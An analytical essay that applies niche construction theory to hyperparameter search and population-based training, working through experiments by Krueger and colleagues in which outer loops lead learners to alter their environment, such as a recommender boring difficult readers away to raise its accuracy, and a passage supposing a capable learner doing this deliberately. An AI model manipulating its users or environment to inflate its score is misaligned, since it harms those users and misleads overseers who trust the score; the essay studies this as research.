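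An earlier version of the work, *Evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions under isolation by distance* (2023), describes the model in detail. Individuals lose some fitness by changing a shared resource for better or worse, and the change spreads between patches and gradually decays. The outcome depends on whether the change tends to end up in the same places as the lineage of the individual that made it. When both stay close to where they started and the change decays slowly, selection favors improving the resource. Selection tends to favor spoiling it when organisms or the resource move a lot, when the change decays quickly, or when either organisms or the resource travel much further than the other. For example, a toxin that drifts far away while its producer's offspring settle nearby mostly affects other lineages. Simulations in which many variants competed at once closely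 matched these predictions.

However, two features of the model qualify the claim that spite evolves readily. First, Mullon and colleagues assume that the loss to the actor starts at zero and rises more steeply than the effects of its behavior. Small amounts of harm therefore involve almost no loss, and spite can begin to evolve if the harm has any tendency to fall on other lineages. Second, the advantage is small in a large population. In the version where all adults die after breeding, their formula implies that an individual can gain at most 1/(ND − 1) of the total harm it does, or about a thousandth in a population of 1,000. In contrast, help that reaches only one's own descendants can return its full value if each patch holds one adult. The model therefore shows that selection can favor harming others at some loss to the actor, even without recognition of relatives, but it gives little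 reason to expect harm that involves a large loss to the actor in large populations.

### Simulations and the order of events

Lehmann's equations combine everything that happens to the carrier during its life in s. Simulations can separate building, moving and selection, and their order matters. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2022), in *The factors that favor adaptive habitat construction versus non-adaptive environmental conditioning*, simulated 512 sexually reproducing individuals in groups of 2 to 32. The unaltered environment halved fitness, and building reduced the fitness of the most active builders by 1%. Individuals moved between building and selection in one version, and after selection in the other.

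If individuals moved before the altered environment affected their survival, higher dispersal led to less building, as Lehmann's formula would suggest. If they moved afterward, dispersal had almost no effect except in groups of two, even when every individual moved, because the builder had already benefited from its work by the time it left.

In Lehmann's model, faster decay makes a costly trait harder to evolve because less of the benefit reaches later generations. In the simulations where selection came first, however, the genetic tendency to build rose with the rate of decay. Scheiner and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a short-lived improvement benefits mainly the builder and its immediate offspring. Each new builder also has more to gain when the environment decays quickly, whereas a durable improvement may already be there when the builder is born.

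In the largest groups, when individuals moved first and 20% of the change decayed per generation, about half of the values were close to no alteration and about a third were close to the maximum, which was 2.4 times the optimal change. Scheiner and colleagues suggest that some populations overshot the optimum and could not get back because the change decayed too slowly for the environment to return to a state in which less building was an advantage. They found this pattern only within a narrow range of settings, but it shows that selection among builders can leave a population with more of a useful alteration than is best.

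Variation between places also made building harder to evolve. Individuals in this model can't adjust their effort to local conditions, so if patches along a line each need a different amount of building, individuals in each patch need different genes. Such differences evolved only under very strong selection. Random changes over time had almost no effect. Scheiner and colleagues conclude that selection favors building under a "relatively narrow set of circumstances". That conclusion is more convincing because the simulations began with a substantial amount of building and imposed only a small fitness penalty on it. Scheiner and colleagues also distinguish building that selection has favored from incidental changes, which may be large even if selection never favored causing them. The changes earthworms make to soil by burrowing may be an example.

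An organism can also adapt to its environment instead of changing it. In *The evolution of habitat construction with and without phenotypic plasticity* (2021), Scheiner, Barfield and Holt compared building with plasticity, the ability to develop differently in different environments. When individuals built before the next generation was born, populations capable only of building had higher average fitness than those capable only of plasticity, except when the benefit of building was lowest. When individuals built after selection, so that the next generation received the benefit, plasticity did better if the benefit was low. Having both abilities never raised average fitness above that of building alone.

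Scheiner and colleagues infer from this that natural populations will usually show one response or the other. But a higher average fitness in one population doesn't show that its strategy would spread in another. Under full mixing, a builder can raise the population's average fitness and still leave fewer offspring than its neighbors. To find out which response selection favors, one would need to let builders and adjusters compete in the same population.

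### What the formula assumes

Lehmann's condition holds for mutations with small effects, because the chances of descent in P(k,t) are calculated for a population in which the mutation makes no difference. A mutation with a large effect can change who lives near whom, and therefore change P(k,t). The formula also assumes that patches differ only in what their occupants have done to them, and that the number of adults per patch never changes, so it doesn't cover a dam that lets twice as many beavers live in a valley.

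The model assumes that all adults die after breeding, which makes traits that reduce an individual's own fitness unusually hard to evolve. If adults survive alongside their young, benefits to contemporaries no longer cancel out, and Lehmann expects selection for altering the environment to be stronger.

Lehmann, like Mullon and colleagues, also assumes that the environment settles into a stable state when everyone has the same trait. Without a single stable state, the outcome can depend on where the population started, as it may have in the simulations that overshot. Chance also matters more in small patches, where a few deaths can change both the environment and who is left to inherit it. Mullon and colleagues note that studying traits that drive a population extinct or save it would require a model with random environmental changes.

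Even where all these assumptions hold, the formula gives only the direction in which the average trait will move, not whether the population then stays uniform or splits into different types. Prigent and Mullon extended the theory to cover such splits, and let resource consumption evolve together with dispersal. Their model often produced two types, and the average rate of consumption would describe neither. One type consumed heavily and dispersed readily, so its descendants mostly escaped the damage, while the other consumed less and tended to stay, so its descendants inherited the food it had left.

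## What the theory predicts for hyperparameter search and meta-learning

In Lehmann's model, a behavior that changes the environment but lowers the individual's own reproductive success spreads only if those who later benefit tend to be that individual's descendants. An outer loop produces descendants too, because it copies weights or settings from one learner to another. The engineer decides which environment each copy trains in and when to score it. Those two decisions should largely determine whether the outer loop favors learners that change their environment.

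Krueger and colleagues explain their experiments without niche construction theory, and Lehmann doesn't discuss machine learning. The translation from niche construction theory to machine learning below is therefore an inference, as are any predictions not credited to a named source.

### From organisms to learners

| Biological models | Outer loop | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | A chain of copied weights, settings or both | All recommenders that descend from one ancestor |
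| Patch | One copy of the environment | One site with its own readers |
| Dispersal | Reassignment of a learner, or of its copy, to another environment copy | A recommender starts serving a different site |
| Generation | The interval, T | The steps between two rankings |
| Fitness | The score | Accuracy when the outer loop ranks the recommenders |
| Ecological inheritance | The state in which earlier learners left the environment | The readers who remain |

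A learner's score differs slightly from fitness, which counts offspring, because under PBT the score affects how many copies a learner leaves only through its rank. Each round of PBT also replaces only some of the learners, so generations overlap, which should strengthen selection for altering the environment. Lehmann cites work on social traits in which this effect is largest when exactly one individual dies at a time. PBT as Jaderberg and colleagues designed it comes close to that, because each learner copies a better one, if at all, on its own schedule.

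In the earlier example, a site with 100 readers has two new recommenders, one that predicts better and one that bores 25 difficult readers into leaving. Each recommender's accuracy depends on which audience it serves.

| | All 100 readers | The 75 who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictor | 78% | 82% |
| Boring recommender | 75% | 80% |

The better predictor wins whenever both recommenders serve the same audience. The boring recommender can win only if it serves a reduced audience while the better predictor serves a full one, in which case its 80% beats the better predictor's 78%. How likely that comparison is depends on how the outer loop is organized.

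### Random and Bayesian search

In random search, each trial usually has its own environment throughout. Suppose the 25 readers leave after 100 steps. An engineer who scores the trials before then will choose the better predictor, while one who scores them afterwards will choose the boring recommender. If the score is the average over the whole trial, the boring recommender overtakes the better predictor only after 250 steps, because the early steps at 75% lower its average.

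This doesn't depend on relatives or copying, because the trial that changes the environment also receives the benefit. The effect therefore belongs to the first term of Lehmann's condition, the trait's effect on its own carrier. *Individuality Through Ecology* describes a biological parallel in which cells grow in patches with limited food. The number of cells a patch sends out to found new patches depends on how many are alive at dispersal. Cells that grow fast and use up their food may do well if dispersal comes early and badly if it comes late.

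Random search selects only once, so it can pick out a boring recommender that arose by chance but can't build on it. Bayesian optimization can build on earlier results, so if a certain setting tends to drive readers away and trials with that setting score well, the search will move toward it. This requires the setting to reliably produce the behavior when a new learner trains from scratch.

If the engineer reuses one site for successive trials without bringing back the readers whom earlier trials drove away, later trials start with an easier audience. The statistical model would then attribute the resulting improvement to the later trials' settings, even though earlier trials caused it.

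### Population-based training

Under PBT, a successful learner stays in its environment, while its copy takes over the environment of the learner it replaces. The copy has the original's skill, which is stored in the weights, but not any easier audience the original has created. On any full site, a copy of the better predictor therefore scores 78% from its first step, while a copy of the boring recommender scores 75% until it has driven the readers away itself.

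If the interval is longer than 100 steps, this makes no difference, because the copy reaches 80% before the outer loop first ranks it. If the interval is shorter, the copy may rank near the bottom and be replaced. But the original still scores 80% and keeps supplying new copies. When a new copy overwrites another copy of the same ancestor, it keeps boring the same readers, and the site keeps losing them. PBT should therefore slow, but not stop, the spread of changes that take longer than one interval to raise the score.

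One of Krueger and colleagues' test environments shows the same process in its simplest form. At each step, a learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises the next reward in that environment by one point. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 per step, and one that always defects scores −½. Defecting after a cooperative step earns ½, and cooperating after a defection earns −1.

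If the interval is two steps or longer and PBT uses the reward on the last step, that reward depends on what the same learner did one step earlier. Consistent cooperators then outscore consistent defectors, so PBT copies cooperators. The outcome is less obvious when the interval is one step, because a newly arrived learner's reward depends on what its predecessor did. Krueger and colleagues work through an example with five learners.

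1. All five cooperate and score 0. Learner A then switches to defecting and scores ½, so PBT copies it over learner B.
2. B now defects in an environment where the last action was cooperative, and scores ½. A has its own earlier defection to contend with and scores −½. PBT copies B over A, which changes nothing because both defect.

They write that the cycle then repeats, but their rewards imply a different outcome. On the next step, A and B both score −½ and the three cooperators score 0, so PBT copies a cooperator over one of the two defectors. Two steps later, it copies a cooperator over the other defector. This supports their main point that PBT can sustain cooperation even when it looks only one step back. A defector scores well in an environment that another learner left in good condition, but its defection then lowers its own later rewards.

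Lehmann's reasoning gives a rough threshold for when cooperation benefits a learner. Suppose a share m of learners moves to a random environment at each step. A cooperator loses half a point and receives its own one-point benefit with probability 1 − m, so it has an expected gain only if m is below one half. PBT with five learners replaces one per step, so m is about 0.2. Context swapping moves every learner at every step, which raises m to 1 and leaves only the half-point loss. The threshold is rough because PBT puts copies of the best learners where the worst ones were, rather than placing them at random.

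Krueger and colleagues describe the same mechanism as a correlation between a learner's current behavior and the state of its environment. They treat this correlation as separate from optimizing over a longer time, and say that either can be enough to reveal the incentive. In biology, limited dispersal creates this correlation between a gene and the places its carriers have altered.

### Gradient-based meta-learning

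An outer loop can work without ranking and copying learners. Krueger and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, which samples actions and makes those followed by higher rewards more likely. Their outer loop applied it to the sum of rewards over the last T steps, so it counted every later gain within that period directly, and descendants didn't need to inherit the environment.

In the cooperation game, cooperating at all T steps loses T/2 points and gains T − 1 points before the period ends. The net effect is T/2 − 1, which is −½ for one step, zero for two and positive from three steps on. If only the last step is scored, cooperation is favored by half a point at T = 2, because the loss from the first step is ignored. This difference could matter in practice, since an engineer might treat a summed score and a final score as interchangeable. Krueger and colleagues found that the incentive stayed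 hidden at T = 1 with REINFORCE, but not with PBT.

Instead of selecting one of the two recommenders, a gradient can also push a single learner toward both predicting better and driving readers away, reaching 82% accuracy. Higher accuracy would then not be evidence that the learner wasn't driving readers away.

However, the result depends on how the engineer calculates the gradient. REINFORCE uses rewards that occurred, so it includes gains that came through the readers even if nobody modeled them. An exact meta-gradient differentiates through the inner loop's updates and includes only the effects represented in that calculation. If the final score comes from a fixed held-out dataset, changing the readers can't improve that data, although it may still change what the learner trains on.

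*INFUSER* (2026) applies this kind of two-level training to language models. A generator supplies the material on which a solver trains, and the outer loop scores the generator by the solver's performance on held-out data. The generator changes the solver's training environment by design, but it can't raise its score by making the test easier. The simplest outer loop would try a change to the generator, retrain the solver and keep the change if the score improved. *INFUSER* rejects this method because a separate training run for each attempt would take too much compute. Exact meta-gradients are also impractical for large language models, so *INFUSER* uses an approximation. For models of this size, available compute currently limits how many rounds of selection an outer loop can run.

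### Learners that share one environment

If all the recommenders take turns on one site, they share the same audience. When the boring recommender drives some readers away, the remaining audience is easier for every recommender to predict. The boring recommender scores 75% to the better predictor's 78% before those readers leave, and 80% to 82% afterwards, so the outer loop chooses the better predictor in both cases.

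Lehmann's formula for finite populations gives the same answer. With only one patch, every later occupant descends from someone in that patch, so P(k,t) and 1/D both equal 1 and effects on later learners have a weight of zero. Selection therefore disfavors changes that help everyone but put the learner making them at a disadvantage, and it favors damage to the shared environment if the learner responsible gains from it immediately.

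This assumes that the altered environment doesn't suit some learners more than others. Suppose a specialist has 96% accuracy on regular readers and 50% on difficult ones. It is less accurate than the original recommender on the full audience (73% against 75%) but more accurate on the reduced one (81% against 80%). A specialist that also drives readers away can therefore gain on the original even on a shared site, though it would still lose to the better predictor. The same thing happens in the two-locus models, where one trait changes the environment and another benefits from the change.

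Games between learners provide some evidence on shared environments. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained 50 learners with PBT and had them play in groups of five. In one game, Cleanup, learners collect apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted water source, and cleaning earns no reward. When PBT scored each learner on the apples it collected and groups were formed at random, the total reward settled at zero.

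This looks like the predicted failure of improvements that disadvantage the learner making them, but another condition in the experiment complicates that interpretation. In theory, grouping cooperative learners together should help, because the benefits of cleaning then go mainly to others that also clean. In practice, it helped only when each learner also had a small "reward network", tuned by the outer loop, that changed how much the learner valued the rewards of others. A likely reason is that the inner loop trained each learner to collect as many apples as it could for itself, which removed any tendency to clean before PBT could select for it. The zero result may therefore be due more to the inner loop than to selection between learners.

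Wang and colleagues also solved the problem when groups were formed at random. All five players shared one reward network, which the outer loop scored on the whole group's reward, while it scored each learner's weights individually. So whether an outer loop favors maintaining a shared environment depends on whether it scores the individual or the group.

Learners may alter their environment even when selection doesn't favor costly alterations. In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (2023), Nisioti and Moulin-Frier simulated agents with a gene that raised or lowered the quality of the places where they reproduced. Offspring lived wherever their own genes allowed, rather than inheriting their parent's place. The gene had no direct cost, and the agents kept changing their surroundings. When they all shared a single place, these changes made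 conditions so variable that the population suffered mass extinctions, whereas having many places stabilized it.

### Copying settings and copying weights

An outer loop that copies only settings can spread only what those settings reliably produce, but one that copies weights can also spread an accident of training. Suppose 100 recommenders train under identical settings, and one happens to develop a habit of boring difficult readers. If the outer loop copies only that learner's settings, about one in 100 of the new learners will develop the habit, the same proportion as before. If it copies the weights, every copy starts with the habit.

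Outer loops can gain a lot by selecting among chance differences in training. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, gave 32 learners the same fixed settings, so that population-based training (PBT) could copy only weights. On two simulated robots, the population did better than 32 learners trained separately. In other cases it did worse, and they attribute this to repeated copying making the learners too similar. In a set of 3D games, Jaderberg and colleagues compared full PBT with versions that selected only settings or only weights. Copying good weights alone helped somewhat, but selecting both worked best.

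Some engineers copy weights between agents without selecting on settings. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) trained nine agents for 30,000 episodes at a time. It then compared each agent with another picked at random, and if the other had done significantly better in the last 3,000 episodes, the agent received the other's weights but kept its own settings. If those agents had been able to alter their environments, this scheme would have combined late scoring with exact copying of whatever behavior had succeeded.

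But selecting only on settings isn't always safer, because settings can include far more than a learning rate. Wang and colleagues treat the parameters of their reward networks as settings, and argue that tuning them builds long-run results into the rewards each learner pursues from step to step. An outer loop of this kind could make a short-sighted learner act on a long-term incentive without copying any weights. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an outer loop that revises the procedure for improving an agent's harness, the code around the model, so that agents improve faster on new tasks. Such code could include an instruction to alter the agent's environment, and copying the code would then pass on the behavior as dependably as copying weights.

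### Two effects of the interval

A longer interval between the outer loop's score comparisons gives the environment more time to change, but it also means fewer comparisons. Suppose a behavior immediately lowers accuracy by 2 points but creates an easier audience, which eventually adds 10 points. Each step adds 1% of the remaining gain. The net change in score multiplied by the number of comparisons in 1,000 steps roughly measures how strongly the outer loop favors the behavior.

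| Interval | Net change at the end | Comparisons | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −1.0 | 100 | −104 |
| 30 steps | +0.6 | 33 | +20 |
| 80 steps | +3.5 | 12.5 | +44 |
| 300 steps | +7.5 | 3.3 | +25 |
| 1,000 steps | +8.0 | 1 | +8 |

These figures assume that each interval starts with an unaltered environment, as it does for a copy that has just arrived on a full site. Very short intervals protect against the behavior, and the risk is greatest at intermediate lengths. Krueger and colleagues expected shorter intervals to make failures more common because they give the outer loop more chances to act. That fits their cooperation game, where the benefit comes after one step, but the prediction is different for an audience that changes slowly.

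Experiments on ordinary tasks confirm that population-based training (PBT) favors quick gains when the intervals between selections are short. Doulazmi and colleagues ranked their learners every million steps and compared the results with random search, which they describe as PBT with an infinite interval. On a simulated two-legged walker, PBT led random search 3,822 points to 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps, PBT had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. One example of a quick gain is lowering the learning rate, which often brings an immediate improvement but makes it harder to find a better way of walking later.

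One way to make population-based training (PBT) less short-sighted is to add groups of learners with selection intervals up to 50 times as long, and to let successful learners move between groups. This beat both PBT and random search on all five simulated robots. But if the learners could change their environments, longer intervals would also give slow changes time to raise the learners' scores. An engineer who lengthens the interval may therefore reveal an incentive to change the environment that the short interval had hidden.

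### Where the analogy is weak

Wang and colleagues call the copying of weights "Lamarckian", after the theory that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Lehmann's basic rule should still hold for this kind of inheritance, because it depends on whether later occupants resemble the learner that altered the environment, however that resemblance arose. Predictions about speed don't hold, because genes mutate rarely and without direction, while the inner loop changes every copy at every step, always toward a better score on its own objective. If showing dull articles makes the current prediction worse, training will gradually remove the habit between rankings. The outer loop can then maintain the habit only by copying it faster than training removes it.

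Lehmann's formula also assumes weak selection, whereas selection under PBT is very strong. Suppose that one of ten learners has a trait that always puts it and its copies at the top, and that PBT replaces the bottom two with copies from the top two. The trait will typically take over the population in about five rounds. Ranking also ignores the size of score differences. A learner that sacrifices some accuracy and drops from third place to eighth suffers no penalty and may survive long enough to benefit from the sacrifice, but if it drops to ninth, it is replaced. The formula should still predict the direction of selection when effects on the score are consistent, but its exact thresholds will not apply to PBT.

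Because selection depends only on rank, lowering a rival's score can help a learner as much as raising its own. Learners in separate environments can't affect each other, so they gain nothing this way. This would be more of a concern in a small group of learners that share one environment.

Populations of learners are also small. Jaderberg and colleagues used between 10 and 80 in their game experiments, and found that results varied more with ten or fewer. Even if ten learners are equally good, repeated copying will eventually leave only one lineage, so a useless trait in one learner has a 10% chance of becoming universal. One population full of recommenders that drive readers away is therefore weak evidence that selection favored the behavior. Larger populations reduce the role of chance, but Krueger and colleagues point out that they are also more likely to contain an exceptional learner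 for PBT to copy. The predictions should hold on average across many runs, though not necessarily in each one.

Engineers can choose what counts as success, whereas nobody does in nature. This mostly makes the theory more useful, because engineers can set the dispersal rate, the interval and the score directly. Biologists have studied a similar situation, called ecological scaffolding. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* explains that outside conditions can make groups subject to natural selection before they can reproduce as groups, and that people could create such conditions deliberately.

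Whether a selected trait persists after the outside conditions end is less certain. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, modeled cells that either divide or leave to found a new patch. If cells left at a fixed rate, that rate evolved back when the original conditions returned. If cells responded to how crowded their patch was, the new behavior could persist, but only if it was also stable under the original conditions. By analogy, an environment-altering habit should fade after PBT is switched off if the inner loop penalizes it, but could remain if the inner loop neither rewards nor penalizes it.

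The biological models also assume that new traits arise without regard to their effects. A capable learner might work out that a smaller audience would raise its later score, and act on this at the first chance. A small population or a short run would then offer much less protection, because the behavior would no longer have to appear by accident. Such a learner might also make changes that benefit only later, unrelated learners, which selection alone would not favor if they lowered its own score. The theory can still predict which learners an outer loop will copy, but not what a learner with foresight will do before the outer loop has acted. Moving that learner to another environment would remove the reward for altering the first one, but not the learner's ability to alter it.

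## Experiments with very small learners

The learners in the first experiments were too simple to plan ahead. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, the entire learner was two numbers, and in another it was a single number. If learners like these come to alter their environment, the training process must be responsible.

Simple learners also make good behavior easier to interpret. A learner with only one or two numbers to adjust is unlikely to behave well just because it hasn't yet learned to act on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues call these experiments unit tests, after the short checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code. A learner fails the test if it gives up some of its current score to make its environment easier.

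### A worse guess now for an easier one later

A Cambridge reading group introduced the 2019 workshop paper by Krueger and colleagues with the example of a system that predicts when a person will want coffee. Once the system has learned that the person drinks coffee in the morning, it wakes them when they try to sleep in, which makes its prediction come true. The prediction test is a much simpler version, in which a bad guess about one number makes another easier to guess.

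At each step, the learner guesses two numbers. It receives no inputs, so it can learn only which pair of guesses works best on average. The second number always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first also has mean 0, but its variance is σ² on noisy steps and 0 on quiet ones. If the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the next step is quiet; otherwise, it is noisy.

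The score is the squared error. When a number has mean 0, the expected squared error of a guess c is the number's variance plus c², so the best guess for the current step is always 0.

| Guess for the second number | Expected error on that number now | Expected error on the first number at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ² |
| just above 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 |

The higher guess adds 0.25 to the current error and removes σ² from the next one. A learner that always makes this guess has a lower total error if σ² is more than 0.25. With σ² = 1, its total error per step falls from 2 to 1.25.

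Ordinary training can't discover this, because each update depends only on the current error, which shrinks as the guess moves toward 0. Without an outer loop, the learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments almost never failed the test. Adding population-based training (PBT), which ranked the learners by their error on the last step of each interval, made large populations fail often. Failures were also more common when the interval was short.

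Population size and interval probably matter because the error on a single step is a noisy measure. If one learner always guesses just above 0.5 and another always guesses 0, the first is calculated to have the smaller error on only about 66% of steps when σ² = 1. PBT therefore needs many comparisons to favor the higher guess reliably, and large populations and short intervals provide more of them.

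Ordinary training moves the guess back toward 0. If each update moves it 2% of the way toward the latest outcome, a guess of 0.6 will on average stay above 0.5 for nine steps. If each update moves it 20% of the way, the guess falls below 0.5 after one step. If PBT copies learners at short intervals, it can copy a high guess before training lowers it. Krueger and colleagues started the learners with learning rates between 0.01 and 1, and PBT copied each learner's rate along with its guesses. Low rates preserve a high guess for longer, so they should tend to spread with it.

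### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The other unit test is the cooperation game from the discussion of PBT above, a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gives half a point more than cooperating in either row, but always cooperating earns more in the long run than always defecting. A learner that cooperates with probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per step. Raising p by 10 percentage points lowers the current reward by 0.05 but raises the long-run average by the same amount.

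In this test, learners are supposed to be myopic, so defecting is the intended behavior. A learner that cooperates accepts a lower reward now and improves the state it will face next. Krueger and colleagues count a learner as failing if it cooperates more often than it defects.

The learner can't see its previous action. Its only parameter sets its probability of defecting, and REINFORCE adjusts that parameter using the current reward alone. Without an outer loop, the learners almost always came to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT) as the outer loop, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. PBT produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval between PBT steps was short enough.

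A larger population is more likely to start with an outlier that PBT can copy. Each learner's parameter starts at a random value, and about 2% of learners begin by cooperating at least 88% of the time. So a population of 10 will usually contain none, while a population of 1,000 will contain about 23.

Ordinary training also does little to correct these outliers. If q is the probability of defecting, the average push toward defection is proportional to q(1 − q). It is about 25 times weaker for a learner that defects 1% of the time than for one that defects half the time, because a learner that seldom defects rarely receives the higher reward for defecting. Once PBT has filled a population with steady cooperators, the inner loop will take a long time to change them. In the prediction test, by contrast, training corrects the guess more strongly the further it is from 0.

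Learners might also cooperate by chance or because training failed, so Krueger and colleagues varied the immediate effect of cooperating as a check. They write the reward as

1 if the previous action was to cooperate + β if the current one is − ½,

with β = −½ in the main test. At β = 0, cooperating costs nothing now, and above 0 it pays immediately. These versions provide a baseline for how often learners cooperate when they have no immediate reason to defect.

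The unit tests provide little evidence about how often adding an outer loop changes behavior in practice. Krueger and colleagues deliberately made the change to the environment easy to cause and very rewarding, and its benefit arrives after one step. The higher failure rate at short intervals may therefore not carry over to environments that change slowly.

### Why cooperation can survive an interval of one step

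Most surprisingly, PBT led to cooperation even when T was 1, although defecting always raises the current reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with the five-learner example described earlier, in which a defector among cooperators gains only on its first step.

The example starts with five cooperators, so it shows how cooperation can survive at T = 1 but not how it begins. If one of five defectors switches to cooperating, it earns −1 on its first step. PBT ranks it last and overwrites it before it can benefit from having cooperated, so cooperation can't spread from a single switch.

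Cooperation can spread if some learners are already steady cooperators. They earn 0 while defectors earn −½, so PBT copies one of them into a defector's environment. The copy earns −1 there and may be overwritten at once, but probably by another cooperator, which earns 0 because the last action in that environment was cooperative. Large populations are more likely to include steady cooperators from the start, which may be another reason they fail more often.

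The example also leaves out the inner loop and assumes that each learner sticks to one action, whereas the real learners choose at random. A learner that cooperates with probability p has a p(1 − p) chance of having just switched from cooperating to defecting, which earns the highest reward, ½. It has the same chance of having just switched the other way, which earns the lowest reward, −1. Learners that switch often therefore appear at both ends of the ranking, and PBT copies them about as often as it overwrites them.

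With the starting values in this test, about 21% of learners would score ½ on a typical early step. They would fill the top 20% from which PBT copies, so steady cooperators, which score 0, would not be copied. Steady cooperators gain an advantage over steady defectors only once fewer learners are switching back and forth. The five-learner example therefore plausibly explains how a population stays cooperative, but a population with a random start would reach cooperation less directly than the example implies.

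### Separating a longer time horizon from correlation

PBT could reveal the incentive either by optimizing over a longer period than the inner loop does or by exploiting the correlation between a learner's current behavior and the state of its environment. Krueger and colleagues tested each mechanism with an algorithm that has only that mechanism.

The experiment with a longer time horizon used the REINFORCE outer loop described earlier instead of PBT. This loop maximizes the total reward over the last T steps. As expected, the learners cooperated only when T was more than 1, because at T = 1 the total is just the current reward. The result also shows that the problem isn't specific to copying and ranking.

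The correlation experiment used Q-learning without an outer loop. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, called its Q-value. This one gave no weight to future rewards, so each Q-value was the average reward that had followed that action. It took the action with the higher Q-value 90% of the time and picked at random the other 10%.

If the learner's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, and the learner would defect. But the learner usually repeats its previous action, so most of its records of each action come from steps that followed the same action. The averages therefore mix the effect of an action with the circumstances in which the learner usually takes it. The pneumonia model made a similar mistake when it rated asthma patients as low-risk because they usually received better care.

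In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time. Both of its Q-values stayed at about −0.07, and in the runs that Krueger and colleagues describe in most detail, it cooperated on roughly 80% to 90% of steps. These figures are consistent, because a learner must switch to defecting as often as it switches back to cooperating, so two equal averages of −0.07 imply roughly the following pattern.

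| Previous action | Current action | Steps out of 100 | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 80 | 0 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 6 | −1 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 6 | ½ |
| Defected | Defects | 8 | −½ |

The 86 cooperative steps earn −6 in total, and the 14 defections earn 3 − 4 = −1. Both average −0.07 per step, so neither action looks better.

The learner keeps returning to this balance. While it cooperates, an occasional random defection earns ½ and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly and earns −½ each time. It has few earlier records of defecting, so the new losses quickly lower the average, and it goes back to cooperating.

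In the other 20 runs, the learner always came to defect, with Q-values of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. A learner that defects 95% of the time should average −0.45 and −0.95, so these results were also as expected.

Cooperation appeared only after a special initialization. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and earning −½, and made the initial state cooperative. The memory made defecting look bad, and the initial state let the learner earn 0 instead of −1 for cooperating on the first step. Without this kind of start, the learner always defected. The experiment shows that correlation alone can sustain cooperation, but not that correlation is likely to produce cooperation from an ordinary start.

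The two controls also don't show how much each mechanism contributes under PBT. Unlike the REINFORCE outer loop, PBT didn't add up rewards over time, because it scored only the last step of each interval. Even at T = 10, that step's reward depends only on the last two actions. PBT's preference for cooperators could be described as a longer time horizon, since it rewards the consequences of an earlier action, or as correlation, since cooperators tend to be in better states. Separating the two would require changing which learner inherits the state while keeping the interval the same.

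### Whether the Q-learner's cooperation can last

Krueger and colleagues extended some Q-learning runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 and still saw cooperation, but they didn't prove that it would continue indefinitely. Later theoretical work partly answers the question of whether it would.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learners whose rewards depend on their general policy as well as the action they take. One of their examples is a self-driving car. If it drove carefully only on randomly chosen days, other drivers would treat it the same every day, and the data would favor careful driving. If it always drove carefully, other drivers would learn that they could cut it off, and its trips would take longer.

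Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses must be the best available given that the learner follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates. In the prisoner's dilemma against one's own past, defecting scores half a point more than cooperating under any fixed policy, so only constant defection is ratifiable and a Q-learner can't settle on cooperating.

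But the cooperating Q-learners never settled, and instead alternated between long spells of cooperation and short spells of defection. Bell and colleagues also show that if a learner keeps alternating while its random exploration gradually fades out, any two actions that each keep a lasting share of the steps must earn the same when played constantly. Constant cooperation earns 0 and constant defection earns −½, so a permanent split of 86% to 14% would be impossible. Their conditions don't rule out a learner whose spells of defection become so rare that its share of cooperative steps approaches 100%. In the 2020 experiment exploration stayed at 10%, so these results don't apply to it directly.

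The closest thing to a replication comes from economics, where researchers worry that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analyze two Q-learners with no memory of past rounds playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has two dollars and can put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money, but both earn more if both contribute than if neither does.

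In simulations with a high g, the learners cooperated most of the time, with irregular spells of defection. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. When one learner starts to defect, the other soon does the same, and defecting then brings both low rewards. Their estimates for defecting fall, while their estimates for cooperating hardly change because they seldom cooperate during such a spell, so both return to cooperation. The learners explore independently, but their estimates are linked because each one's rewards depend on what both do.

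For two learners with identical starting estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza derive a threshold for the exploration rate ε:

ε = 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At or above this rate, the learners always end up defecting. Below it, some starting estimates lead to defection and others to a state in which they cooperate at least half the time. The threshold doesn't depend on how much the learners value future rewards, so it also applies to myopic ones.

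This result can be applied to the 2020 experiment because a learner that plays against its own previous action is much like one that plays against a twin with the same estimates, as long as those estimates change slowly. Contributing to the pool lowers a player's own payoff by 2 − g and raises the other player's by g. In the 2020 test, the loss from cooperating is half the gain it produces, so g = 4/3. The threshold is then about 29%, well above the 10% exploration rate that Krueger and colleagues used. The theory therefore predicts that the outcome depends on the starting point, as they found.

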